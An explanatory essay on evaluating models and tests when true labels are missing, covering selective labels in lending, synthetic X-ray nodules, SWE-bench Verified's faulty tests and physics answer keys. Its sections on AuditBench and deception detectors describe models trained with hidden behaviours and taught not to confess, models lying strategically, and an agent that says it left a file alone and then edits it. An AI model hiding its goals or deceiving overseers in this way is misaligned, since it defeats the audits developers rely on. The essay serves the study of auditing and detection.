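The most reliable remedy for selective labels is to randomise some of the decisions. Suppose the bank picks 40 of the 400 refused applicants at random and lends to them anyway. If 30 repay, about three quarters of all the refused applicants would probably have repaid, and the model was wrong about those applicants.

To estimate the model's accuracy on all the applicants, the bank can give more weight to the people whose outcomes it was less likely to see:

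$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in O} \frac{\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]}{p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of applicants, $O$ is the group whose outcomes the bank sees, and $p_i$ is the probability that applicant $i$ would be in that group. The numerator is 1 if the model's prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. The 600 accepted applicants each have a $p_i$ of 1. The 40 each have a $p_i$ of 0.1, so each stands for ten refused people. The model was right about 540 accepted applicants and 10 of the 40, which gives (540 + 100) / 1,000, or 64%, with a margin of error of about five points. The bank had believed the figure was 90%, and ten of the loans it made to correct that estimate went bad.

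Without randomisation, researchers have to estimate $p_i$ from the records. They must then assume that everyone had some real chance of being observed and that the records include everything that affected the decision. Schoeffer and colleagues tried this weighting when training some of their models, but neither assumption held for the cardiac arrest patients. Some patients had almost no chance of continued treatment, and the data left out things that families had told doctors.

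When randomising a decision would be unacceptable, as with withdrawing life support, Ghassemi and colleagues suggest looking for natural experiments, in which people in similar circumstances happen to be treated differently. For example, if a bank assigns applications to loan officers by rota and one officer is more lenient than the rest, that officer's extra loans show whether people the others would have refused repay. They don't show whether applicants whom every officer refuses would have repaid.

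A simpler precaution is to record a new model's predictions but show them to nobody until the outcomes are known, so that the model can't influence those outcomes. In intensive care, though, the doctors' own predictions would still influence them.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest predicting something that can be known, such as how experts assessed similar patients. Such a model can be tested properly, but only as a predictor of expert opinion, and the hospital would have to tell families this. They also recommend training models with several plausible ways of handling the missing labels and showing where the predictions differ. A doctor who saw both "under 5%" and "over 70%" for the same patient would at least know that the records can't show which estimate is right.

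## Can answers be fixed by construction or checked by machine?

Researchers who build their own test cases know the answers in advance because they planted them. For some other questions, a machine can check an answer by running a program or verifying a proof. Neither approach needs a person to judge every item, though people still decide what to plant and what the machine should check. Some answers remain unknowable, such as how a patient would have fared if doctors had continued life support.

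### Nodules that somebody put there

A chest X-ray flattens a three-dimensional body into one image, so a radiologist who labels it can easily miss a small tumour behind the heart. Schultheiss, Schmette and colleagues (2021), in *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data*, avoided this by simulating X-rays with nodules (small growths) in known positions. They added the nodules at random places in the lungs in three-dimensional CT scans, then calculated what an ordinary X-ray of each altered chest would look like. Projecting the nodules without the chest gave an exact map of where they were.

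Nine radiologists and two neural networks searched 201 of these images for 370 nodules. The radiologists found 67% of them on average, with 52 false alarms. The better network found 72%, with 66 false alarms. On a measure that combines the two kinds of error, that network scored 0.81 and the average radiologist 0.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The comparison may still favour the network. The radiologists had 20 seconds per image, and one of them had been in the job for a month. All the nodules were rotated and resized versions of 19 real ones, and the network seems to have trained on the same 19 that appeared in the test. The scans were new to the network, but it had seen thousands of inserted nodules and the radiologists had not. The labels are correct, but the same program made the nodules for both training and testing. Schultheiss and colleagues think 19 shapes probably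 don't cover the variety of real tumours, and write that applying the network to real X-rays "remains challenging".

The answers still depended on the judgement of a single radiologist with three years' experience, who checked that the 21 original scans contained no nodules. If the radiologist missed a real nodule, anyone who found it was marked as raising a false alarm.

Some evidence suggests that training on synthetic nodules helps a network detect real ones. *Detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiographs* describes earlier work in which adding synthetic nodules to the training data raised the share of real nodules found from 49.4% to 52.0%, at the same rate of false alarms. But it reports no known earlier detector that was trained only on synthetic nodules and then tested on clinical images.

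Software engineers use planted cases to estimate the number of natural ones, with an explicit assumption about how easy each kind is to find. Suppose they plant 50 bugs in a program, and testers find 40 of them along with 20 genuine ones. If genuine bugs are as likely to be found as planted ones, the testers found 80% of both, so there were 25 genuine bugs and 5 remain. If genuine bugs are half as likely to be found, there were 50 and 30 remain. Planting more bugs wouldn't show which assumption is correct.

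Some synthetic data have no planted answer. Högberg and colleagues describe medical projects that generate variations on real data and then ask experts to label the new cases. Those labels have the same problems as any other expert opinion.

### Language models with a planted secret

Developers want to know whether a language model has picked up unintended goals or habits. To measure how well an auditor finds them, researchers need to know what is there, so they train models to have a particular secret.

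Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or offering Anthropic researchers only praise. They trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor, questioning each target and submitting ten guesses. An LLM judge decided whether any guess was right.

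The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools it could use, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder secrecy training. On the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and had the stricter secrecy training, it succeeded in 22.2%.

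The best choice of tool also depended on the planting method. The best tool overall had the target model continue many pieces of raw text instead of answering questions. It found the secret in 86.6% of attempts on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse. A model that has just been trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well produce another one when it continues a text, so the text-continuation tool probably works partly by recovering the planted material. Testing only on document-trained models would have greatly overstated how well it works.

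Nobody knows which group is most like a model that developed an unwanted behaviour in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find, because brief extra training changes a small and recognisable part of the model. They also didn't remove Llama's existing quirks, so an auditor that reported a real problem instead of the planted one would fail, like the radiologist who found a real nodule.

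### Lies that nobody can label

Planting works for nodules because the researcher controls the thing the label describes. It works fairly well for flattery because anyone can read the model's replies and see whether it flatters. Lying is harder to plant because it also depends on what the speaker believes and intends.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider detectors meant to warn developers when a model is strategically deceiving them, meaning that it is trying to create a false belief to achieve something. Testing such a detector requires examples that are certainly deceptive and others that are certainly honest. They argue that researchers don't have these, and that existing test sets contain cases that could be explained in other ways.

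- The model may be following a habit. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.
- It may be playing a part. In one benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and gaze, as a novelist would.
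- It may believe what it says. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept saying so even after they invited it to stop role-playing. The same invitation almost always ended the secret-agent kind of act.

These experiments are weak evidence at best. Smith and colleagues also prompted models to judge whether the benchmark's scenarios were realistic. The newer models' output was mostly "no", but the question itself may have made that output more likely.

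If researchers train a model to hold a known false belief, they can count its later denials as lies only if it actually holds the belief. Training on documents that assert something doesn't guarantee that the model believes it. Researchers have to question the model to find out, which doesn't work if they have also trained it to hide the belief. They could instead look for the belief's effects on what the model does, but this limits them to beliefs that have such effects.

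Another option is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and label a case as deceptive when the model states its intention to deceive there. Smith and colleagues accept this as a partial solution for current models. It creates a problem much like the one with bilirubin and the liver score, because a detector that can read the same reasoning can recover the label by looking for the stated intention. If a model deceived without writing down its plan, the case would be labeled "honest", and a detector that caught the deception would be marked wrong.

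Actions may be better evidence. If an agent says it has left a file alone and then edits it, its action conflicts with its words. Researchers can also vary what the other party knows. A poker player who bluffs only when opponents can't see the cards is responding to what the opponents believe, and a similar pattern in a model would be hard to explain as a reflex. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can yet show that present detectors work on strategic deception, not that the detectors fail.

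### Checking a program without an answer key

In software testing, a test oracle is a way to determine whether a program's output is right. Often there isn't one, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. For example, people may write a program to forecast the weather or find the cheapest delivery route because nobody could do the calculation by hand, so nobody can say what the program should have returned.

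One response is to test relations between outputs, which testers call metamorphic testing. A tester may not know the sine of 37°, but it must equal the sine of 143°, since an angle and its difference from 180° have the same sine. If the program returns two different numbers, at least one is wrong. The same idea works for models. A diagnosis shouldn't change when someone makes a scan slightly brighter, and a forecasting model that gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance has made a mistake whether or not it rains.

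Such checks need no labels, but a program can pass them and still be wrong, as Regnault's air thermometers might have been. Suppose a faulty program triples the angle before it calculates the sine. It passes the test above. It also passes two other standard ones: that the sine of $-x$ is minus the sine of $x$, and that

$$\sin^2 x + \sin^2(90^\circ - x) = 1$$

Yet it returns 1 for the sine of 30°, when the answer is 0.5. Checking this one known value reveals a fault that checking the three relations did not. Likewise, a model that misses every small tumour will still miss them when the image brightness changes, so checking that its output stays the same won't reveal the fault.

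### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Programmers also write tests with definite expected results, which seem to make coding ideal for automatic evaluation. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, became a standard measure of programming ability on that basis. A model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the developers fixed it. It changes the code, and the computer then runs tests the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should now pass, while others check that nothing else has broken.

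The projects' developers wrote the tests to go with their own fixes. OpenAI introduced the set in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier one, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems. But in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

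About a third of the 138 problems had tests that were too narrow. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Nearly a fifth had tests that were too wide. One of these problems described a single fault, but its tests checked for the repair of three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. This is still well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that solved none of the 82 could score at most 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

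Some models solved such problems because they had seen them in training. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required but the description left out, which it knew from the project's release notes. If a narrow test requires an arbitrary name, a model that solves the problem afresh may fail it, while one that remembers the developers' fix passes.

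An audit of failures can't find the opposite mistake, where the tests accept a bad solution. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review changes that had passed the tests. They found many not good enough to accept. Maintainers may reject working code, for instance because it is hard to read, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the answer was wrong. The review does show that passing the tests is a lower standard than the one working programmers use.

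OpenAI recommended that developers move to another set, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that set too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's tasks are broken.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. A proof covers every case, and a computer can check it. In Lean, the most prominent system for this, a person or an AI model writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. It makes no difference who wrote the proof or how long it is. If the proof passes, the formal statement is true in the sense that mathematicians normally require, unless the kernel has a bug or someone has added an axiom (Lean can list the axioms a proof uses).

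The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something else. A theorem may also begin with conditions that nothing satisfies. For example, "Every number that is both even and odd is prime" has a valid proof because no number is both even and odd.

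A famous result from 2026 shows how much can depend on one condition. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, as Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues note in *TheoPhysEval* (2026). The problem concerns the equations for the flow of a fluid such as water:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ any outside force. The question is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to Live Science's report of September 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*

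The official problem allows a smooth force $f$, so the result counts, but someone who reads only that "the equations blow up" might assume that $f$ is zero. The theorem for zero force is a different one, and Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of it in November. If the formal version had omitted the requirement that the force be smooth, Lean would still have accepted the proof, but the theorem would have been much less interesting, because an infinite force can easily produce infinite speeds.

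People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though these are usually far shorter than the proof. The risk of a wrong statement is greater in a benchmark with thousands of problems that an AI model has translated into Lean. If the model misread a problem, it may have stated an easier one, and any system that proves the easier one gets full marks.

### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

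Most scientific questions have no formal proof to check, so evaluators compare a model's answer with an expert's. The best models are now sometimes more accurate than the experts who wrote the answers.

Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, got the right final answer to 49. At first it seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each of those cases.

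The review covered only disagreements, but this is less risky here than on a yes-or-no test. Nearly all the answers were hard-to-guess numbers, so a model and a specialist who made unrelated mistakes would almost never reach the same answer. They could still agree if they used the same wrong method. On a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used formulas that hold only in five dimensions. If the specialist had done the same, both models might have been marked correct and Astra incorrect. Some specialists had also used AI tools to solve their own problems, so a model's mistakes could have entered the answer key directly.

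Answer keys in physics benchmarks often contain errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine apparent mistakes by GPT-5.6 Sol on six such benchmarks and decide what had gone wrong.

| Benchmark | Faulty question or reference answer | Correct answer marked wrong | Model's own mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
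| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | – | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | – | 2 |

The model was at fault in only 19 of the 308 cases. Many of the others came from automatic graders that failed to match equivalent answers written in different forms. PHYBench's grader gave no credit for a tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had the same quantity written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

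After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. That rise deserves some caution, because the physicists looked for faulty questions only among those the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, then removed the ones they found. Removing them was right if they really were faulty, but removing 86 failed questions from a set of 202 would by itself raise a score of 47.3% to about 82%.

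CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence because the physicists checked all 50 questions, including those the model had answered correctly. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. They could see the model's answers as they worked, which may have influenced some of the repairs. For CritPt they had no official answers, so they derived their own.

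### Is checking easier than answering?

Specialists can correct their own solutions after seeing a model's answer partly because checking is often easier than solving. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller numbers, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The check needs no answer key, so it works just as well when the solver knows more than the checker.

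One physics problem uses the same difference. The solver is given a curve and must find a differential equation that produces it. Whoever set the problem could start from an equation and draw its curve, which is another way of planting an answer. The solver has to work in the other direction, and none of the five AI systems that Chandra and colleagues tested solved the problem.

A claim that something doesn't exist can be as hard to check as it was to produce. Someone can easily confirm a reported security flaw by running the attack, but checking a report that a program has no flaws can take as much work as the original search. The same is true of claims that a route is the shortest or that a scan shows no tumour. Evaluators can therefore count a model's false alarms much more easily than its misses. Checking an argument can also require the same knowledge as making it.

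If people can't check a model's answers, they may still be able to train it with labels worse than its own. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI tested this by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. They hoped GPT-4 would outperform its teacher, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They measured how much of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's accuracy with true labels the student could recover using the teacher's labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 90% with true labels but 75% with the teacher's, it has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 often recovered a good part of the gap on language tasks, but much less when learning which chatbot answers people prefer.

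In 2024, Moses Charikar and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, such a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with the teacher's labels. A student that matched every label would have learned every error. Outside that setting, only true labels can show whether a disagreement corrects the teacher's error or introduces a new one. The OpenAI researchers had true labels but kept them from the student.
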